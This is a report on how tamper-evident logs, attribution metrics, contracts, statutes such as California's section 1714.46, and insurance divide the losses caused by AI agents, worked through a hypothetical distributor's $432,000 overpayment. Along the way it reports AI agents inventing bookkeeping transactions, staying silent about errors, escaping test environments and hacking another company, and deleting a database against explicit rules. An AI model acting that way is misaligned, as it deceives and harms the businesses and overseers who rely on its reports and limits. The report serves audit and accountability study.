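Here is how the distributor's log might look, with four characters standing in for much longer hashes:

| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | This entry's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02, invoice agent booked $480,000 | None | 7c1e |
| 2 | 09:14:09, invoice agent approved entry | 7c1e | b209 |
| 3 | 09:16:31, payment agent released $480,000 | b209 | 41fa |

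Suppose someone later changes the first amount to $48,000. The hash of entry 1 becomes, say, e58d, which no longer matches the 7c1e recorded in entry 2. If the person also updates entry 2, its hash changes and no longer matches the one recorded in entry 3.

An insider could recalculate all three entries and produce a log with no mismatches. The distributor can guard against this by sending the latest hash to its outside accountant every evening. Anyone who then compares the log with the accountant's copy will see that 41fa does not match. The copy would also reveal that someone had deleted the last entry, which the links alone cannot do.

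Nian and colleagues rank logs by how well they resist tampering. Logs that anyone can edit unnoticed rank lowest, followed by logs that allow only additions, hash-linked logs, and logs with digital signatures that outsiders can verify. They caution that adding a signature later shows only that nobody has changed the log since it was signed, so somebody could have changed it before then.

A hash-linked log with an outside copy proves that nobody has altered the entries since that copy was made, but not that the entries were true or that the log is complete. If the agent writes "compared invoice with quotation" without opening the quotation, the log will preserve the false statement. An action that nobody recorded leaves no broken link, so if the payment agent can reach the bank by a route that bypasses the log, a payment could be missing from the table above without any sign of it.

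### Measuring how much of the chain survives

Nian and colleagues propose two measures of how well a log connects actions to people. "Attribution" here means the technical task of identifying each participant, not the legal step of treating the action as a company's act.

*Attribution Completeness* is the share of relevant actions for which the log identifies everyone in the chain:

Attribution Completeness = actions with a fully recovered chain ÷ all relevant actions

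*Attribution Chain Depth* is the average number of participants that the log identifies, counting back from the program that carried out the action and stopping at the first gap:

Attribution Chain Depth = total participants recovered ÷ all relevant actions

Suppose the distributor's agents took four relevant actions:

| Action | Full chain, starting with the program that acted | Participants in chain | Recovered from log |
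|---|---|---|---|
| Read quotation | File tool, invoice agent, manager | 3 | 3 |
| Book order | Ledger tool, invoice agent, manager | 3 | 3 |
| Pay supplier | Bank connector, payment agent, invoice agent, manager | 4 | 2 |
| Email supplier | Mail tool, invoice agent, manager | 3 | 1 |

The log fully recovers two of the four chains, so Attribution Completeness is 2 ÷ 4, or 50 percent. Attribution Chain Depth is (3 + 3 + 2 + 1) ÷ 4 = 2.25, against a true average of 3.25. The depth is hard to interpret without the true average, because a company with longer chains can score higher while missing more of them.

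Both measures weight every action equally. If the agent also read 96 other files and the log linked each read to the manager, Attribution Completeness would rise to 98 percent, but the $480,000 payment would be no easier to trace. A company should therefore measure payments separately from routine reading. It also needs to know the true chains to calculate either figure, so the measures suit planned tests better than investigations.

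*Auditable Agents* does not report either measure for a working business system. Nian and colleagues instead bring together three studies of their own tools:

- They scanned the code of six well-known open-source agent projects and found 617 security problems, 44 percent of them critical. In most cases, a tool accepted input from the model without checking it. These are indirect evidence about logs, since a system with weak security is unlikely to keep trustworthy ones.
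- They placed a checkpoint between agents and their tools. It blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set and wrongly flagged 1.2 percent of 500 harmless actions. It also wrote a signed, hash-linked log, with a typical delay of 8.3 thousandths of a second per action. The log identified the program that acted, but not the whole chain behind it.
- They hid statistical signals in the text that four to six cooperating agents produced, so that an auditor could work out who wrote what without a log. This identified the right agent for 82 to 87 percent of the text. In a harder test, after they had removed all the agents' names, the figure was only 22 to 24 percent, against at most about 4 percent for other methods.

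The delay in the second study is negligible for an agent that takes seconds to choose each step, so speed is not a good reason to go without a signed log. The third study is far too inaccurate to settle a dispute over who released a payment. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they have not audited a system from start to finish and say that independent researchers should repeat the work.

### Dividing responsibility among agents

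Even a complete chain does not show which participant caused the harm. *Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) addresses this with a log in which each agent signs every message and cites the earlier messages it acted on. The system removes any action that had no effect on the outcome. It then reruns the incident without each of the remaining actions, or with a missing action restored, to see whether the harm still occurs. It treats an agent as at fault only if the agent's conduct contributed to the harm and broke a duty the company had registered in advance.

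Du and Chen's main test used a team of AI agents solving school mathematics problems: a planner, three solvers, an agent that combined the answers and one that checked them. They introduced faults and compared each method's division of responsibility with the correct one. The usual approach, asking a language model to read the log and identify the agent at fault, had an average error of 0.589. Audita's average error was 0.159, even though it had no access to the correct answers to the problems.

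In at least 95 percent of the failures, a solver shared responsibility with the agent that combined the answers, which had a duty to catch the mistake. Shared responsibility can't be recorded with a method that allows only one agent to be held responsible. Responsibility could also be shared at the distributor if the invoice agent misread a figure and the payment agent failed to compare it with the purchase order.

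Du and Chen also simulated robot accidents based on 42 public accident records. In 300 accidents that were nobody's fault, Audita assigned no blame, while the language models always named someone, even though the prompt allowed them to answer "none". When the researchers forged entries, Audita's findings did not change, but the same analysis on an unsigned copy of the log blamed an innocent participant in all 450 attempts. That comparison is the best evidence here for signing each entry.

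Audita has an advantage over other methods in these results because Du and Chen define the correct answer using the same theory of responsibility that Audita applies. All the evidence is simulated. When agents conducted 31 percent of their coordination outside the log, Audita could not detect some of the responsibility, but it still did not assign any wrongly.

Exact reruns also require an unchanged model that behaves identically each time. The distributor uses a vendor's hosted product, so it could only do repeated reruns and make a statistical estimate, and only if the vendor still had the old model. On a set of ordinary logs that could not be rerun, a reduced version of Audita identified the responsible agent 41 percent of the time, no better than the language models. Du and Chen offer their findings as evidence for courts and insurers, not as a legal division of liability.

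### Why an agent cannot be its own witness

An agent's own description of its work is the easiest log to keep, but it can leave out the most important information, even when the agent writes it at the time.

Du and Chen tried the reduced version of Audita on ordinary logs from 184 failures by teams of AI agents. In 58.7 percent of the failures, an agent whose role was to check or direct the others stayed silent through the decisive error, so anyone who relied on that agent's messages would have had no warning.

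Agents may record things that never happened, as models did in Penrose's bookkeeping test when they invented transactions to make the accounts reconcile. They may also mention a problem so vaguely that nobody notices. South and colleagues imagine a medical agent that cannot process a video in a patient's records and bases its diagnosis on the text alone. It adds a standard note that it did not use all the available information, but the physician overlooks the note.

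If an accounting agent cannot open a supplier's quotation and reports only "invoice processed", the manager has no reason to check the price. But the file system records the failed attempt whatever the agent reports. An audit trail should therefore come from the programs that receive the agent's requests, such as the ledger, the file system and the bank connector, and the agent should not be able to edit it.

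The agent's notes are still worth keeping as claims to check. A note reading "no quotation found" can lead an investigator to the problem, and a note that contradicts the file system's log is evidence that the agent is unreliable. In its concept paper, NIST asks how agents can log their actions and intent in a tamper-proof way. A tamper-proof log can preserve an agent's statement of its intent, but the statement may still be wrong.

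Independent logs also help only if someone acts on them. In *Patco*, the bank's software scored the thieves' payments as unusually risky, but nobody at the bank responded.

### Storage, privacy and reading time

Storage is the smallest cost. Suppose an agent posts 40,000 entries a year, each with two megabytes of instructions, messages and document text. The log then grows by 80 gigabytes a year, and eight years of it fits on an ordinary hard drive.

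Privacy is a more serious objection. A payroll agent's full log would duplicate salaries, bank details and perhaps medical notes, often in a system that more people can open than the original. Delegation adds another risk because an identity provider that handles every login can see which services each person's agents use. European data-protection law requires businesses to keep no more personal data than they need. Nian and colleagues suggest recording selectively, encrypting entries and removing sensitive details, but they have not established which of these methods preserve enough information for an audit.

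A company can keep the payslip in the payroll system and put only its hash in the log. An investigator with access to the payslip can then confirm that it is the version the agent read, while someone who sees only the log learns almost nothing about it. The program should add a random value before hashing, because otherwise a colleague could hash every plausible salary until one matched. Storing only the hash also lets the company erase the payslip when the law requires without breaking the links in the log, although the hash is then of little use as evidence.

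The hardest part of tracing to reduce is the time people spend reading logs. If each of the 40,000 entries involves 30 recorded steps, the log has 1.2 million lines a year. At five seconds a line, reading it would take about 1,670 hours, close to a full working year for one employee. Nobody will do that, and an agent that reads the log instead may overlook the same things as the agent that wrote the entries.

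Fixed rules can pick out the few log entries that deserve attention: payments above a set amount, changes to a supplier's bank details, use of credentials that nobody assigned to the agent, and actions that cannot be traced to a person. The distributor's order would have triggered the first rule at 09:16:31, when the agent released the payment. If the alert had gone to the purchasing manager's phone instead of a monthly report, she could have called the bank while it might still have been able to stop the payment.

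## Who finally bears the loss: deployer, vendor, developer or insurer

Nearly everyone harmed by the distributor's agent will claim from the distributor, because it employs the workers, the calls were its own, and no claimant has to find out which model the agent ran on. If the distributor wants somebody else to bear the loss, it has to bring its own claim afterwards.

The supplier may have to repay the extra $432,000 if its own quotation gave it reason to notice the error. The distributor is unlikely to recover the loss from the accountant, even if she was careless, because laws such as California's Labor Code generally make employers cover what employees lose in doing their jobs. The other possible sources of recovery are the vendor, the developer and the distributor's insurers.

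### The excuse that California removed

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars the companies behind an AI agent from defending themselves by blaming the agent. It added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, effective 1 January 2026. If a plaintiff alleges that AI caused harm, a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" it may not argue that the AI did so autonomously. The section covers systems that infer from their input how to produce an output, which includes AI agents but probably not scripts that follow fixed rules.

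The section expressly allows a defendant to raise any other affirmative defence, including evidence about causation or foreseeability, and to offer evidence that someone else was at fault. If the distributor's agent sends a customer a false account statement and she loses money, the distributor can still argue that she would have lost it anyway, that nobody could have expected such an error, or that the vendor was at fault for removing a safety check.

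These exceptions address an objection from business groups. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) analysed the bill in June 2025, when it contained only the prohibition. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce feared that courts would exclude all evidence about an AI system, even where it bore on causation, foreseeability or another party's fault. The enacted text protects the use of evidence on all three issues.

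The section therefore changes less than its wording suggests. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025) called the banned argument a "theoretical defense" that nobody appeared to have used in California, and said the bill did not impose strict liability. The nearest example the committees found was Air Canada's claim about its chatbot. According to another analysis for the California Legislature, companies sued over AI had instead relied on free speech, a federal immunity for online services, or gaps in the plaintiff's case. The bill's co-sponsor at the University of San Diego told the governor that even the opponents agreed with the rule.

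Foreseeability is the difficult part, because a company barred from arguing that the AI acted by itself can still argue, perhaps on the same evidence, that nobody could have foreseen what the AI would do. Blycha and colleagues persuasively answer that negligence law requires a defendant to foresee the kind of harm, not the exact way it happens. Businesses know from published incidents that agents exceed their instructions, so a deployer should have expected the risk that its own agent would act unpredictably. Monroy warns in *How Rogue AI May Shape Corporate Liability, Responsibility* that jurors may likewise treat an agent's unexpected conduct as evidence of inadequate safeguards.

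In California, defendants whose negligence together causes a single financial loss are generally each liable for all of it. Even if the vendor was also at fault, the customer could therefore collect the full amount from the distributor, which would then have to pursue the vendor for its share.

Section 1714.46 can also help a deployer, because it applies to whoever is the defendant. If the distributor sues its vendor, the vendor can't use the model's autonomy as a defence either. But the section doesn't affect other defences, including a limit on liability in their contract.

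No court appears to have applied section 1714.46 yet. The issue could arise in a suit that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, filed against OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In July, an OpenAI agent had escaped from a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, another AI company. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that the state calls OpenAI's practices a public nuisance and wants a court to change them and take the resulting profits. OpenAI replied that every major laboratory had identified the same problem. Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reports that a nonprofit had already sued over the hack, alleging that OpenAI knew hundreds of its agents were out of control. Both suits concentrate on what OpenAI knew, so the plaintiffs may never need section 1714.46. Because OpenAI both developed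 and ran the agent, neither suit will settle how a deployer and its vendor should share a loss.

Utah acted first with a narrower law, which since 2024 has barred businesses accused of breaking the state's consumer-protection statutes from arguing in their defense that generative AI made the statement or did the act. As Baker Botts explains, Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act, which took effect on the same day as California's section, concentrates on intentional misconduct, and an agent's unprompted mistake would rarely qualify. The EU's AI Act assigns duties to particular companies in the supply chain however autonomous the system is, but does not give victims a general right to compensation. The European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025.

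### The FTC and "rogue" agents

Federal regulators have reached a similar position without a new law. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, objected to "this anthropomorphizing of these tools". He said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks what to do about the tool. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) gives a fuller account, in which Ferguson also said that when AI companies had claimed a system slipped out of their control, audit trails later showed it following instructions.

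An agent broke explicit safety rules when it deleted the database of PocketOS, a software company. But as Brinsa points out, the agent used only access that people had left available to it, so the company's choices still explain much of the damage.

The remarks suggest how the FTC may enforce existing law, but they do not bind courts. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, goes too far in treating Ferguson's comment about audit trails as a de facto federal standard for logs. Ferguson's earlier record also shows limits to what he would require of developers. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce fake reviews, because he thought a provider should answer for a customer's misuse only if it knew or had reason to know of it. The FTC set aside its order against Rytr in December 2025.

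The FTC has since opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluation group METR over agents that left their test environments, Zweifel-Keegan reports. None of this is likely to return the distributor's money. The agency acts for the public, and in 2021 the Supreme Court ruled that the FTC could not obtain refunds under the provision it had mostly used to get them.

### What the contract lets a deployer recover

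The distributor's most direct route to its vendor is their contract, and most standard contracts leave little to recover. Three examples, in their 2025 versions, follow the same pattern as the payroll vendors' terms:

- OpenAI's terms for business customers generally capped either side's liability at what the customer had paid in the previous 12 months.
- Anthropic's commercial terms had a similar 12-month cap. They also made the customer decide where a person should review the model's output, and told it not to rely on factual statements without checking them.
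- Salesforce, which sells ready-made business agents, capped its liability at 12 months' payments for the service that caused the loss.

OpenAI and Anthropic both promised to defend business customers against certain intellectual property claims. Those promises could help a customer whose agent copied a protected image, but not one whose agent paid the wrong price.

A liability cap matters only if the vendor has broken a promise, and a vendor that supplies its product "as is" makes few promises. The contracts usually also exclude indirect losses, and the vendor would call the $432,000 an indirect result of a software error. The distributor could reasonably reply that it bought the agent to pay invoices, and that an overpayment is the most direct loss such an agent can cause. Even if the distributor won that argument, it would recover no more than the cap.

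Courts sometimes refuse to enforce these limits. In *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that a contract cannot limit damages for willful injury, although it can for an ordinary breach. A vendor might therefore lose its protection if it kept an agent running after learning that the agent invented payments, but would keep it if it had merely sold a fallible agent. English law goes further in protecting customers, generally requiring a liability cap to be reasonable when a business contracts on its supplier's standard terms, though many international supply contracts are exempt.

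Consumers and regulators also do not have to respect a division of risk between a vendor and its customer, according to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, whose analysis PYMNTS summarises. Despite the limits, someone who received an unlawful call could sue the vendor for the full statutory amount if the vendor helped make the call. The vendor may then demand the money from its customer, because many contracts, like Gusto's, require customers to cover claims that arise from their own automations.

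Baker Botts suggests that deployers check a vendor's contract for how well the vendor documents the system's behaviour, which claims it will cover, and how its liability cap works now that neither company can blame the AI. For an agent that moves money, the most useful addition would be a higher cap for specific failures, such as a payment above a limit the vendor promised to enforce.

### When the vendor acts as an agent

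*Mobley v. Workday* offers people outside the contract a way around it. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's screening software, and every one rejected him. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He sued Workday, alleging that its software discriminated by race, age and disability.

In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin dismissed Derek Mobley's claim that Workday was an employment agency, but let him try to prove that it was the employers' agent. Federal discrimination statutes define an "employer" to include an employer's agents. According to Mobley, employers had handed Workday part of their traditional job of deciding which applicants to reject and which to advance. The judge contrasted this with a spreadsheet or an email program, which only carries out the employer's criteria. In May 2025 she allowed the age discrimination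 claim to proceed as a collective action. Neither ruling decided whether Workday's applicant-screening software discriminated.

The reasoning fits AI agents well because it depends on what work the customer has handed over. A vendor whose product chooses which suppliers to pay or which people to phone is more like Workday than like a spreadsheet maker. Still, the decision rests on the wording of discrimination law, and most other statutes lack that wording. The Fair Labor Standards Act has similar wording, since it defines an employer to include anyone who acts in the employer's interest "in relation to an employee". But courts applying it ask who hires and fires, sets schedules and pay, and keeps the records. A payroll vendor might keep the records, but that is rarely enough to make it an employer.

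Agency law could also help the distributor itself. Under the Restatement of Agency, an agent owes its principal reasonable care and must stay within its authority. If the vendor had agreed to run the accounts payable department, the distributor could argue that the vendor had breached both duties. The vendor would reply that it only licensed software, and that the contract had narrowed any duty of care. If the distributor did prove that the vendor was its agent, it may have to answer for what the vendor did and knew.

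### Why product liability mostly misses these losses

Product liability lets an injured person sue a manufacturer they have no contract with, and courts and legislators are extending it to AI. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal court in Florida allowed product claims over a teenager's death to proceed against a chatbot company, and against Google as an alleged supplier of components. Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s Order Can’t Stop Courts from Shaping AI Accountability* expects plaintiffs to allege defective design and missing warnings, and says companies throughout the supply chain could face claims.

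The EU has gone further by statute. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI, as a product. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A court judging whether the product was defective must consider its ability to keep learning after sale. The manufacturer stays liable for defects in updates under its control, must disclose relevant evidence if the claimant presents a plausible case, and cannot exclude its liability by contract.

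These provisions don't help the distributor because the directive doesn't cover its losses. Only individuals can claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. The directive excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes, as well as data used for professional purposes. Under the recitals, purely economic loss does not by itself trigger liability.

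If a German subsidiary's agent overpays a supplier, underpays its staff and corrupts the ledger, the overpayment and missing wages are purely economic losses, and the ledger is professional data. However, if the same agent wiped an employee's family photographs from her own phone, she could claim for their loss.

American law reaches much the same result through the *economic loss rule*. When a product causes only financial loss, courts usually limit the buyer to its remedies under the contract, because the buyer could have negotiated a warranty or a lower price. That reasoning fits a deal between two large companies better than one in which a small business accepted standard terms by clicking "I agree". A suit described in Daily Journal's *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* faces a further problem. Robin Feldman, a law professor, told the newspaper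 that such cases raise the question of whether AI models are more like libraries or active advisers, and that a court will weigh the alleged defect against how a fix would affect the product's output. An agent that pays invoices is closer to an adviser than a library, but the economic loss rule would still apply.

### What insurers exclude and what they sell

Insurers have begun to treat AI as a separate risk. Verisk, whose standard wording many US insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for general liability policies in January 2026. One excludes injury, property damage and advertising claims that arise from generative AI, while another excludes only the advertising and similar personal claims. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already drafted an exclusion for directors' and professional liability policies that applies to almost any use of AI.

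In cases like the distributor's, the exclusions have received more attention than they deserve, because ordinary policies would have paid little anyway. General liability insurance covers bodily injury and property damage, so it does not cover an overpayment. Crime policies usually require theft or fraud, so they would not usually cover an agent's misreading of an invoice. Employment policies commonly exclude unpaid wages, though they sometimes cover a small amount of legal costs. General liability policies also commonly exclude claims under the TCPA.

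Specialist cover for AI is available. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. Armilla has sold policies through Lloyd's of London since 2025, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company combines insurance for agents with an audit against its own standard. Buyers need to check which events trigger payment. Armilla has said its cover would not pay for every mistake, but might pay if a system's accuracy fell from, say, 95 percent to 85. Such a policy could pay after a bad update spoils thousands of entries, but might pay nothing for a single $432,000 error by an agent that otherwise performs as expected.

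### Dividing the distributor's losses

The amount the agent cost the distributor is smaller than the amount the distributor must pay. It would have owed its workers the $351,000 in overtime, and the payroll tax on it, even if the agent had worked perfectly. Only the doubling is an extra loss. Leaving out legal fees, and assuming that the supplier keeps the money and no court increases the award for the calls, the losses are:

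| Loss | Amount |
|---|---|
| Overpayment to the supplier | $432,000 |
| Doubling of unpaid overtime | $351,000 |
| Marketing calls | $1,500,000 |
| Total | $2,283,000 |

Suppose the distributor pays its vendor $40,000 a year, and their contract has a 12-month cap. If the distributor proves a breach, the three companies would share the loss like this:

| Party | Share |
|---|---|
| Vendor | $40,000 |
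| Developer | Nothing |
| Distributor | $2,243,000 |

The distributor bears about 98 percent of the loss. It has no contract with the developer, and the vendor could recover its own $40,000 from the developer only if the model had failed to meet a commitment in the developer's terms. If the supplier had to repay the $432,000, the distributor's share would fall to $1,811,000.

The wage claim has an extra obstacle. In *Lyle v. Food Lion* (1992), a federal appeals court refused to let an employer recover what it owed under the Fair Labor Standards Act from one of its own managers. A vendor would argue that the same principle protects it. The distributor could answer that suing an outside supplier for breach of contract is a different claim.

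A better contract would change the result more than a better legal argument. If the vendor had accepted liability of up to $1 million for payments above a set limit and for calls without a consent record, and its software had failed on both, it would owe the full $1 million and the distributor would bear $1,283,000. The vendor would charge more for such a promise, but it would also have a strong reason to make sure the limits worked.

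### Should the law move more of the loss?

Many people think existing law is good enough. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, makes that case against AI companies in an op-ed, which she discussed in *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI* (Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers, 2026). Ferguson, her successor and frequent opponent, agrees that existing laws should come first. California's Assembly committee cited Judge Frank Easterbrook's argument that the internet no more needed its own body of law than horses did. The best reason for this view is that a victim can always sue the deployer, which chose the agent, gave it access, expected to profit from it, and can bargain with the vendor over how to share the loss.

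Bargaining over who bears the loss is the weak point, because a business with 200 staff rarely negotiates a software company's standard terms and can't inspect the model or stop an overnight update. Existing law also leaves gaps where a rule depends on intent, as when an agent invents a ledger entry that no employee knows about.

In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (2024), the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin argue that AI programs have no intentions, so rules that depend on intent could let people avoid liability by using a program in place of a person. They propose judging the program's conduct by objective standards and holding the people and companies behind it to those standards, so that nobody owes a lower duty of care because software did the work. A court might require reasonable care, impose strict liability, or presume that someone intended the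 foreseeable results.

The proposal would help in several of the disputes above. In *Quoine*, a court would not have to find a programmer who had thought about the price. The distributor could not avoid a customer's claim by showing that none of its staff had read the agent's message. The main objection is that if prosecutors could presume intent from what an agent did, a manager might face prison for an act she neither wanted nor knew about. The proposal works best for contracts and compensation, where the law already relies heavily on objective tests.

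Courts cannot always shift liability without legislation. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate subcommittee that the main federal hacking statute fits agents badly because it requires a person to access a computer intentionally. Congress would have to amend it. Several senators from both parties want to go further and impose civil and criminal liability on the makers and users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

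The argument for putting more of the loss on vendors and developers is different. They control the model, see failures across thousands of customers, decide when to release an update and can spread the cost through their prices. Yet the developer doesn't know that the distributor gave its agent both banking logins, and making the developer pay for that decision would leave careful customers subsidising careless ones. Under Brinsa's more workable division, whoever writes the agent's default behaviour is responsible for it, the deployer is responsible for access and transaction limits, and the user is responsible for the request. A single company may have more than one of these roles, and a court would still need records good enough to tell them apart.

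Blycha and colleagues propose a new system, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), to settle an agent's authority before a dispute begins. Each agent would appear in a register as a legal object tied to an identified person or company. Machine-readable legal terms would be attached to the agent, and software would check each action against those terms and the law in force at the time. The system could also withdraw an agent's authority. If the distributor had registered a $50,000 limit, the software should have refused the order, and the supplier could have seen whose agent it was dealing with.

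The design by Blycha and colleagues is more ambitious than the delegation tokens described earlier because it tries to apply the law itself as well as a list of permissions, but it also depends on far more people cooperating. Among its limits, they list drafting errors, participants outside the framework and liability that remains under ordinary law, and they leave testing for future work. Even a perfect register would not settle who pays when an agent with a $50,000 limit makes a $45,000 mistake. The agent had authority to spend the money, and the contract would determine who bears the loss.

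Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about who can prevent an error most cheaply. Suppose the distributor makes 20 payments above $50,000 a year and it costs $10 for a person to check each one. That is $200 a year. If there is a 1 percent chance each year of a $432,000 error, the expected loss is:

0.01 × $432,000 = $4,320

The distributor should clearly do the check. For the calls, the vendor is better placed, because it can build software that refuses to dial without a consent record, while 5,000 customers would each have to review their own call lists. For a bad update, the developer or vendor may be the only party that knows anything has changed. No single company is best placed to prevent all three errors, which is a good argument against rules that always assign the whole loss to the same party.

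The party held liable may be unable to pay. A loss of $2.2 million could bankrupt a small distributor, leaving its workers with a valid claim and nobody to collect from. A large developer could absorb the same loss, but a start-up that sells agents might be no richer than its customers. Legislators could require deployers of agents that move money or run payroll to carry insurance, as most US states do for drivers. That would protect the workers without anyone having to decide who was at fault, but it would also require insurers to cover a risk that many of them excluded from their policies in 2026.
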